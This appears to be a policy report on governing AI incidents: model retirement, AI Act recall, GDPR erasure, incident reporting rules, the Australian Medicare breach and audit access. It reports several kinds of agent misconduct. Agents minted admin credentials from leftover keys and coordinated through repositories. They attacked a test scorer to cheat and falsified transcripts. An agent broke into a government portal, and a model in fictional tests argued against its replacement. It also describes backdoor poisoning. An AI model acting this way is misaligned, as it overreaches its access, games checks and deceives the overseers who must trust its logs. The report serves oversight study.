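
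Stopping a process may not end its access. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found the leftover key material, which let them sign new administrator credentials for themselves without an old account or a program that was still running. Revoking a credential doesn't help much if the key used to create new ones is still available. The next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to communicate.

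METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of part of the incident. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Its investigators estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI and read raw transcripts, but relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover the events of 19 July or OpenAI's response, so the evidence for the leftover keys and the model found on 29 July comes only from OpenAI.

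Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company largely concedes this, saying that some early signals could have led to an earlier response and that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

### Retired models that hosts still serve

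Abraham and Bucknall found a 143-day gap between Anthropic's retirement of Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026 and the model's end on Amazon's Bedrock service, but that gap applies in only some of Amazon's regions. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that the model ended on 10 September in nine commercial regions and two reserved for the US government. AWS scheduled the end for 13 November in Seoul, Mumbai, Singapore, Zurich and São Paulo, and for 27 November in central Canada, 221 days after Anthropic's retirement date.

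Other gaps are longer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, but AWS planned to serve it in Canada until 27 November 2026, more than sixteen months later. Cohere withdrew a version of its Command R model in September 2025, and Bedrock served it until August 2026. Abraham and Bucknall found no public notice that explained the difference.

Anthropic's case has an ordinary explanation, which is that Bedrock sets its own retirement schedule, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells customers of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. A customer in Mumbai who read only Anthropic's page could easily think her supplier was serving a model it shouldn't have. AWS also lets customers keep using a model after its end date if they have a private arrangement with the provider.

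A retired model may also exist long after every host has stopped serving it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promises to keep the weights of all the company's publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants to be able to offer them again, partly for researchers and for users who value a particular model. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this policy, on 5 January 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that paying users could still use Opus 3 even then. A model can therefore be called retired when it is no longer generally available, even if nobody has deleted it.

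### Whether persistence shows a plan

A behavior can persist without explanation even though nobody planted it and the system doesn't intend it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. OpenAI later noticed that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

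The company then compared how it had scored the model's answers during training. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's answers as training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures even more than its predecessor, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

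From a user's perspective, the habit had survived the removal of its apparent source and spread to a new model. OpenAI needed its usage data, reward scores and training data to explain why, and outsiders have none of these.

The inference from "unexplained" to "planted" is weak, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 strange, persistent behaviours is planted, and that a first investigation fails to explain 90% of the planted ones but only 5% of the ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 90 planted and 4,995 ordinary ones would remain unexplained, so only about 1.8% of the unexplained cases would be planted. If a search of company records then explained nine in ten of the remaining ordinary cases and none of the planted ones, the planted share would rise to about 15%. The strength of the inference therefore depends heavily on ruling out ordinary causes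 first.

| Ordinary cause | What a user might notice | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | An old answer or another person's data appears | Log of when the software stored each entry and when the entry should expire |
| Memory feature | The assistant mentions a deleted chat | List of saved memories, with dates and the chat behind each one |
| Retrieval | The assistant quotes a document that the company has withdrawn | Log of the passages that the software added to the prompt |
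| Alias | A retired model or an old fault returns under a current name | Dated list of the snapshots behind the alias, and each host's retirement dates |
| Residue in training data | A habit continues in a new model | Training data and reward scores, ideally with a test of a model trained without the suspect examples |
| Leftover keys or copies | An agent regains access, or an old version answers | Inventory of accounts, keys and running copies |

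The woman whose assistant still mentions her nut allergy can start with the memory feature. In ChatGPT, for example, deleting a chat doesn't by itself delete a memory saved from it. She can check her saved memories herself, but she would have to ask the company about most other records. The company may also be keeping her chats for a legal reason. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company. OpenAI had to go on saving such chats until September.

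Failing to find an ordinary cause does not prove that someone planted the behaviour. Better evidence would be an unauthorized change in an access log, or training documents of unknown origin that would train the model to behave in exactly this way. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of where training data came from, which would preserve both kinds of evidence. They also describe a hypothetical attack in which a poisoned coding model adds security holes at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software. A behaviour that looks like an ordinary fault could therefore be deliberate, so an investigator should identify the actual cause rather than stop at a plausible one.

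Showing that a system intends something to persist requires evidence that it acted to make that happen. Anthropic reports something like this in fictional test scenarios, where Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and behaved badly when it had no other option. But Amazon's choice of later dates is enough to explain why Claude 3 Haiku stayed on Bedrock.

The Hugging Face incident fits the idea better, because agents created accounts and shared credentials that gave them continued access. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat. The access was useful for passing a test, a much narrower aim than self-preservation.

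The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators who want to know what an agent was trying to do therefore need logs the agent cannot change.

### Withdrawal and recall under the AI Act

Several rules require something to end, but they differ on whether anyone must prove that it has. Article 20 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems and will not apply before December 2027. A provider with reason to believe that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Under Article 79, a national authority can order an operator to correct,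 withdraw or recall a system within 15 working days at most.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall by their aim, so a measure can qualify without ending all use of a system. A withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall is any measure aiming to have the system returned, taken out of service or disabled. If a vendor switched off its own servers for a recruitment tool and told every customer to stop using local copies, this would count as a recall even if one customer ignored the message. Article 79 goes further by making the company responsible for appropriate action on all the affected systems it has supplied in the EU. Neither the definitions nor Article 79 specifically requires proof that the last copy has stopped running.

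A corrected system must comply with the Act. If the tool still marks down trade union members after retraining, the provider's efforts to fix it don't make it lawful. But someone has to discover that the behaviour has persisted, and a test that doesn't find it would not rule out a rare trigger.

Article 93, which already applies, lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Before the Commission makes such a request, the AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's commitments binding. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so it is unclear exactly what recalling a model involves.

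The answer would matter most for models outside the provider's direct control. A provider can shut down its own API in minutes, but it would have to rely on its contracts to make hosts do the same. If the model is available for download, nobody can retrieve every copy. Article 93 is about supplying the model on the market and doesn't mention deleting the weights, so Anthropic could probably comply with a withdrawal request and still keep the model in storage, as it has promised.

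### Erasure under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to requiring proof that something has ended. Under Article 17, people can have a company erase their personal data on several grounds, for instance that the company no longer needs it or that they have withdrawn their consent. The company must act without undue delay and normally has to tell the person what it has done within a month. It must also tell others who received the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that the company needs for legal claims.

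Article 5(2) requires the company to demonstrate that it complies, so a data protection authority can ask for evidence that the deletion reached the memory feature, the search index and the backups. The user usually gets only a message saying that the company has erased her data. If the message is wrong, she may find out only if the assistant mentions the data again.

Personal data is much harder to erase once it has influenced a model's weights. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A company that claims its model is anonymous must be able to show that people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it, including by asking it ordinary questions. If the company trained the model unlawfully, an authority can order it to delete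 the training data or the whole model, as long as the order is proportionate.

A company may prefer to filter the information out of the model's answers, which is far cheaper than retraining. This protects the person while the filter works, but the information may still be in the weights. If an engineer later removes the filter to fix another problem, the model could start repeating the information without the person being warned.

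### FTC orders to delete models

The FTC has ordered several companies to delete models they built with improperly obtained or retained data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. It also used some users' photos to develop facial recognition software. Under a 2021 settlement with the FTC, the company had to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and any models it had developed with users' biometric data.

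Everalbum had to confirm the deletions in written statements sworn under penalty of perjury, a much more explicit requirement than anything in Article 20 or 93 of the AI Act. But the statements were still the company's own word, and the order did not require an outside expert to check the servers. The FTC's 2023 order against Rite Aid also covered models built from the pharmacy's facial images, and required the company to tell third parties to delete them.

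Such orders bind only the companies that the FTC has already acted against. They also become harder to carry out as more parties handle a model. If a company has trained three other models on the outputs of the model it must delete, someone has to decide whether those three count as products of the same data. A complete bill of materials would at least show that they exist.

### The UK's AI cyber security code

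Of these instruments, only the UK's code has a principle written specifically for the end of an AI system's life. Officials added it after a public consultation, according to the *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025). The principle covers transferring a model or its training data to a new owner and decommissioning a model or system. Under the code, companies that decommission a model or system should securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. Such a clean-up should remove things like the leftover keys that OpenAI's agents found in July 2026.

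The code is voluntary, and nobody has to prove that they have followed it. Some respondents wanted compulsory security requirements, but 80% of those who answered the question supported the government's plan for a voluntary code followed by an international standard. The principle also applies only once someone decides to retire a model or system. An agent can finish its task and leave a working key behind while the company keeps using both the model and the package store, as OpenAI did in early July.

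### Proof of deletion

A failed request is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that a model has been withdrawn everywhere. Anthropic's API returns an error when a customer requests Claude 3 Haiku, and it did so throughout the months when Bedrock still served the model. Hardware attestation can show which files one server has loaded, but it can't rule out copies on other servers.

Encryption offers stronger evidence. If a company has only stored a model's weights in encrypted form, it can destroy the key and make every stored copy unreadable at once, including any backups it has forgotten. An auditor could then check the record of the key's destruction instead of searching for every copy, but would still have to trust that nobody had saved an unencrypted version or another copy of the key.

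Deletion can also destroy evidence. If a company erased a model as soon as it found a suspected backdoor, investigators could no longer test whether the behaviour was planted or came from an ordinary training error. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved the affected models to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began to replace the encryption keys. This preserves the models for investigation, but the public has to trust OpenAI to keep them switched off.

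## What counts as a reportable incident

A company is usually the first to learn that its model has a backdoor, that an agent has a leftover access key, or that an old fault has returned. Whether it must tell anyone depends on how the law defines an incident. Most definitions require serious harm, so a company that catches a problem early may not have to report it.

### Definitions and deadlines

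Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters for software that only gives advice. If a hospital's program wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and he dies after a nurse sends him home, the program contributed indirectly, because the nurse made the decision.

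An online copy of *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty very probably has no practical effect before 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on guidance that explains the definitions and how the duty relates to other reporting laws. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* reports that a final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission's page still listed the guidance as a draft in May, so its examples may still change.

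Article 55 already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't give a number of days. Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets deadlines for signatories and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the harms in the Act. These breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself.

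California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

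New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely adopted this definition but set a shorter deadline.

| Rule | What must have happened | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Awareness of the incident, but the provider must report at once when it finds that a causal link is reasonably likely | National market surveillance authority | No duty to publish reports |
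| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | The same kinds of harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harm | Awareness that the model was involved; a reasonable suspicion that it caused the harm is enough | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No duty to publish reports |
| California SB 53 | One of the four situations above | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
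| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Largely as in California | 72 hours | The developer's determination that an incident occurred, as the governor's office described it | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |

Illinois's SB 315 largely follows the disclosure duties in California's and New York's laws, so its definition of a reportable incident probably has the same limits. Developers can't infer its reporting deadline from those laws, because the two states set different ones.

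China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers unlawful content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that this duty has no direct connection with catastrophic risk. The duty would cover a chatbot that produced banned political content but not an agent that secretly kept access to a server.

### What a report contains

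A signatory's first report under the Code must give the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and what the signatory has done about it. If the signatory doesn't yet know some of this, it says so in the report. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed.

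Knowing the model snapshot, system prompt and filter settings would help an investigator find out whether a change to the system had caused the harm. But the Code asks only for "the model involved", so a signatory could name its model correctly without saying which of several versions the victim had used. The root-cause analysis should provide these details, although the AI Office may not receive it for months.

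The Commission has published a template for reporting these incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, suggests the template should have had a clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

Article 73 also requires providers of high-risk systems to preserve evidence. They must investigate the incident, but they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is one of the few rules that directly restrict undisclosed fixes. For example, a vendor that found its recruitment tool rejecting applicants because of their age would have to report the problem before retraining the tool.

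### Actual harm and loss of control

The definitions differ mainly in whether harm must already have occurred. Article 73 requires harm. The Code mostly does too, but a cybersecurity breach can qualify before it harms anyone. If someone stole a model's weights but had not yet used them, the signatory would have to report the theft within five days. In California, the same theft would be a critical safety incident only if it resulted in death or injury.

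Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Deception of the developer by a model is the only reportable incident that requires no harm. Suppose an agent doing ordinary programming work rewrites its own activity log to hide that it has copied a password. If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even though nobody has been hurt. The same act would not count if researchers had set up a test to see whether the agent would falsify its log.

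The exception for tests designed to provoke deception is sensible, since developers would otherwise have a reason not to run them. But it can be hard to apply when an agent deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as its ability to answer questions about health spending. The exception should not cover that case, because the test was not designed to provoke deception. Deceiving users or outside organisations does not count as an incident, because the definition covers only deception of the developer.

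New York nearly adopted a much broader rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, the escape of model weights and the critical failure of safety controls. These events had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the harm did not have to occur. Later amendments replaced this definition with one close to California's, which gave developers nearly uniform definitions in the two states but removed most of the bill's coverage of near misses.

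### Four events

The next table shows how the rules would apply to four events, assuming each rule is in force and covers the model or system involved. The answers are interpretations, since no authority has published a ruling on such cases.

| Event | Article 73 | Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A silent update makes a chatbot flatter its users | No report unless the chatbot is a high-risk system and causes a listed harm | Report only if it contributes to serious harm, which can include harm to mental health | No report, unless it somehow leads to catastrophic harm |
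| A company finds a backdoor before anyone has used it | No report | Usually a near miss; report within five days if an intruder planted it and the intrusion was a serious breach | No report |
| An agent reaches an outside system during training | No report, since this is not a high-risk use | Report within five days if the breach is serious | Report only if it injures someone, causes catastrophic harm or involves deceiving the developer in the way described above |
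| A behaviour returns after a fix and harms nobody | No report | No report | No report, unless the model deceived the developer to keep the behaviour |

OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows why flattery is hard to treat as a reportable incident. The Code counts serious harm to mental health, so an update that encouraged a user to stop taking essential medication could become reportable. But the company would first have to learn what happened to that user and suspect that its model had contributed. Signatories must review sources such as police reports, news and social media, which makes public cases harder to miss. A small harmful effect spread across a very large number of people might never be linked to any particular person and so might never appear as an incident.

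A backdoor found before it causes harm fits the Code's definition of a near miss, a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they assess their risks, and a near miss can require them to review their safety framework or update their Model Report. They do not have to report a near miss on its own. Near misses appear in incident reports only as evidence of a possible pattern connected with an actual serious incident.

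The returning behaviour also exposes a weakness in the Code's definition of a "resolved" incident. The signatory must have adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the risk, but the definition doesn't require the measures to have worked. A signatory could retrain its model, call the incident resolved and stop sending updates, and the behaviour could return a month later. The signatory would have to report again if the behaviour then caused serious harm. Otherwise, the AI Office might learn of its return only from an updated Model Report.

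### The Australian Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it, in an internal test, to research public spending on medicines. The website, run by the agency Services Australia, offers aggregate statistics to researchers and holds no patient records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

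OpenAI told Services Australia in an email, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen personal information, deleted anything or kept its access. The article reports that the model may also have interacted with three other government websites, but that ministers considered those visits entirely normal.

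| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team finds the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox |
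| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the incident public |
| 29 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry into AI |
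| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review but does not publish the findings |
| 23 November | The government releases almost 100 pages of emails and text messages |

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), an Associated Press report, dates the access to 18 July, but the documents tabled in parliament support the June date. The difference between 18 and 19 June comes only from time zones.

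OpenAI told Services Australia about the incident at least 29 days after recording it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts". Albanese criticised the delay and the use of a public inbox. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that he wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

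### Which deadlines would have applied

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the latest possible deadlines can be calculated from that date. If it knew earlier, all the deadlines would be earlier too.

| Regime | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Latest date, if it applied |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, the agent was not a high-risk system | None |
| Code of Practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August, to the AI Office |
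| California SB 53 | Probably not, since nobody was injured and the agent is not known to have deceived OpenAI | 27 August, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | No, it was not yet in effect and its definition probably would not have fitted | 15 August, to the state's oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, it was not yet in effect | None |
| Australian law | No specific duty to report AI incidents | None |

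The Code is the closest fit, because OpenAI has signed it and Commitment 9 covers a model's entire lifecycle, including development. Whether it applied is debatable. Australian ministers called the impact minor, which makes it harder to call the breach "serious". It is also unclear how the duty applies to an internal model that OpenAI had not placed on the EU market, or to a breach that affected only Australia. If the Code did apply, needing to validate the facts would have been a weak excuse, since signatories can send an incomplete first report.

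The five regimes outside Australia would have sent any report to an authority in Brussels, an EU country or a US state. None of the five required OpenAI to warn Services Australia, which needed the information most because its server was still vulnerable. A notice to the AI Office on 17 August would have reached the Australian government only if someone had passed it on.

The reporting period would also have started late under every regime, because each one counts from when the company learns of the incident. About two thirds of the delay, 54 of 83 days, came before the date by which OpenAI had recorded the breach. A 72-hour deadline could have cut the remaining 29 days to three, but shortening the first 54 would have required better monitoring while OpenAI's agents were working. A company that rarely checks its test runs can meet a very short deadline and still report months after the event.

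### Australia's planned reporting rules

At the time, companies decided for themselves whether to disclose incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this in parliament in October and said they would welcome mandatory reporting, according to *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, an article by the Czech broadcaster ČT24 that cites Reuters. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Some of these companies regularly published reports on how criminals and governments misused their models, which is easier to disclose than a company's own mistake. In September 2026, a week before the Medicare case became public, OpenAI announced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation or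 evade oversight. Because the framework is voluntary, OpenAI decides which cases qualify.

News reports disagree on how firm Australia's new rules are. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says immediate reporting will become mandatory. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the planned standards will require rapid notification and that a new regulator will enforce them. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) stresses that the review itself creates no new duty or reporting rule and sets no start date.

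These accounts are compatible. The recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, while Albanese announced that he intends to introduce it. The government plans to bring its AI bill to parliament in 2027, so an agent could do the same thing again in December 2026 without triggering a specific duty to report.

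The recommended scope is wider than that of the other regimes. It includes "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents caused by agents, and it doesn't require harm. It would probably cover the Medicare case, and it could cover a behaviour that returns after a fix, depending on how the bill defines "misaligned". Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

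### The case for reporting near misses

Aviation offers the best-known example of why near misses matter. In December 1974 a TWA airliner on its way to Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA's pilots.

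The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others can report unsafe situations in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes what it learns. The US aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and it involved no accident or crime. The EU requires aviation workers to report specified types of occurrences, generally within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt.

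The same reasoning applies to AI companies, which build similar agents and run similar tests. If one company's agent exploits a weakness in a common software package, another company's agent may well find it too. A report would let the others check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found few details of how the companies use it, and the agreement doesn't give regulators or smaller developers the same information.

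Unexplained anomalies are harder to fit into this approach. The United pilots knew what had nearly happened, but a company whose model keeps returning to an old behaviour may not know whether the behaviour is harmless or the first sign of a backdoor. That uncertainty is a reason to report, because another company may have explained the same behaviour. It also makes a legal duty difficult to write. A workable rule might cover only anomalies that affect safeguards, access or monitoring and that remain unexplained after a fixed period. It would cover a safety filter that kept switching off, but not ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins.

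### The case against

The first practical objection is volume. Suppose a company runs a billion agent tests a year, and one in 100,000 produces something its staff can't explain. The company would file 10,000 reports. If an official spent two hours on each, that one company's reports would take 20,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for twelve people. A serious warning could easily go unread among them.

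This is a good argument against requiring a separate report for every anomaly, but it doesn't justify exempting near misses altogether. The Code already lets signatories combine similar serious incidents in one report. A regulator could do the same for near misses, asking for a short notice of each severe one and a quarterly count of the rest. A high count may be a good sign, because a company that monitors its agents well will find more near misses than one that doesn't.

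Companies also worry about legal exposure, because a report could help a regulator prove a violation or an injured person win a lawsuit. The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this principle will hold in practice. The Code's statement also cannot stop a court from considering the facts in a report.

Australia's review illustrates the conflict. It recommends exploring protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to an existing rule that limits how government can use information about cyber incidents. It also recommends considering a new offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. If the offence became law without the protection, a company's lawyers might well advise it to say as little as possible. HeadTopics' *Australia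 to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report, says companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, but how much is unsettled.

The aviation model depends heavily on protecting people from punishment when they report incidents, and it only partly suits AI companies. Pilots who report their own mistakes face a possible fine, whereas an AI company might face billions of dollars in damages or lose a product launch. Pilots also have a strong personal interest in preventing the next crash. Complete immunity could let a reckless company escape punishment by filing a report quickly. Aviation avoids this by excluding deliberate violations, crimes and accidents from protection.

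Reports can also reveal security weaknesses. A description of how an agent got through a server's defences would be useful to criminals until the owner repaired the server. This is a strong reason to keep early reports confidential, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. But secrecy also prevents other companies and researchers from learning from the incident. NASA's solution, publishing the lesson without the names, would be harder to apply to AI because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one was involved. Publishing the report after the affected organisation has fixed the problem might work better.

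On balance, the objections support a confidential, simplified system for reporting near misses more than they support having no system. But the evidence from aviation is only suggestive, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

### Whistleblower channels

Every deadline described above depends on the company recognising an incident and deciding to report it. If the company doesn't report, an employee may be the only other source of information. The AI Office's whistleblower channel lets people with a professional connection to a provider report suspected breaches of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has explicitly protected people who report breaches of the Act, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. The authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within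 three months.

The Directive protects reports of unlawful conduct, but not reports of dangers the law doesn't address. It clearly covers an engineer who reports that her company hid a death linked to its model, but it may not cover one who reports that a strange behaviour has returned after a fix, if the company had no duty to disclose it. The Code's clause on retaliation is broader because it covers information about systemic risks, whether or not anyone has broken the law. However, the clause is only an example of good practice for signatories.

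California's SB 53 gives special protection to a narrower group for reporting a similar range of dangers. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

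An engineer who works on ChatGPT's memory feature and notices something alarming may fall outside this group. She could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of any law. Members of the public, including outside researchers, can also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services without going through the company.

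An OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia about the Medicare breach in August would have had an uncertain position under SB 53. The breach involved no obvious catastrophic risk, and OpenAI probably had no duty under that law to report it. The employee might have argued that the agent's access broke laws against computer intrusion, but those laws usually require intent, and nobody had asked the agent to break in. Perhaps no employee even knew of the breach between June and OpenAI's later review.

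## Audit rights: who may inspect, what they may see and when

When a whistleblower tells an authority that a company is hiding a fault in its model, the authority still has to check the claim. A customer who suspects an undisclosed change has to check too. Both need evidence that the company holds, and very few outsiders have a right to see it.

### Audits, evaluations and invited tests

In an audit, an independent outsider uses non-public information to check a company's claims or practices against a standard, then reports a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits for the companies that build the most capable models.

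A company's own evaluation is not an audit, because the company chooses the tests and grades the results. Testing by an invited outside firm is closer to an audit. Suppose a developer gives a security firm two weeks to test a new model through an API. The firm is independent, but the developer chose the firm, the version and the dates, and may also control what the firm publishes. The firm could honestly report that the model refused 98% of dangerous requests and not know that the developer loosened a filter the week after the test. An auditor could check for such changes by asking for the change log.

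Most outside reviews so far have been tests done at the developer's invitation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators have typically tested models through an API and have not seen the developer's live internal systems. An audit right exists only when a regulator can demand further access or a law requires the company to hire an auditor and open its records.

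### What each kind of access can reveal

Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, while white-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. A company can offer something in between, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. It can separately grant access to training data, internal records or interviews with staff, and can allow any of these without the others.

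| Access | Undisclosed change | Hidden trigger | Unexplained persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Shows that answers have changed, but not why | Finds triggers the auditor thinks to try | Shows that a behaviour has returned, but not the cause |
| White-box | Shows whether the weights have changed; misses edits to prompts and filters | Better chance of finding a backdoor, but no guarantee | Can show traces of a behaviour that retraining was meant to remove |
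| Training data | Can explain why a new version behaves differently | Can reveal poisoned documents, if the auditor recognises them | Can show where a habit came from |
| Logs and other records | Show what changed, when and who did it | Show tampering and written instructions | Show leftover keys, copies and stored data |
| Staff | Can describe changes that nobody recorded | Can disclose service codes and special modes | Can explain why an old version is still running |

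Even white-box access would not have helped an auditor investigate the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt, because the model's weights did not change. The auditor would have needed the prompt's edit history and the record of who had logged in. Similarly, reading a shopping assistant's code might not explain why it favours one brand of coffee machine, whereas an employee could quickly tell the auditor about the sponsorship deal.

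### The AI Office's powers

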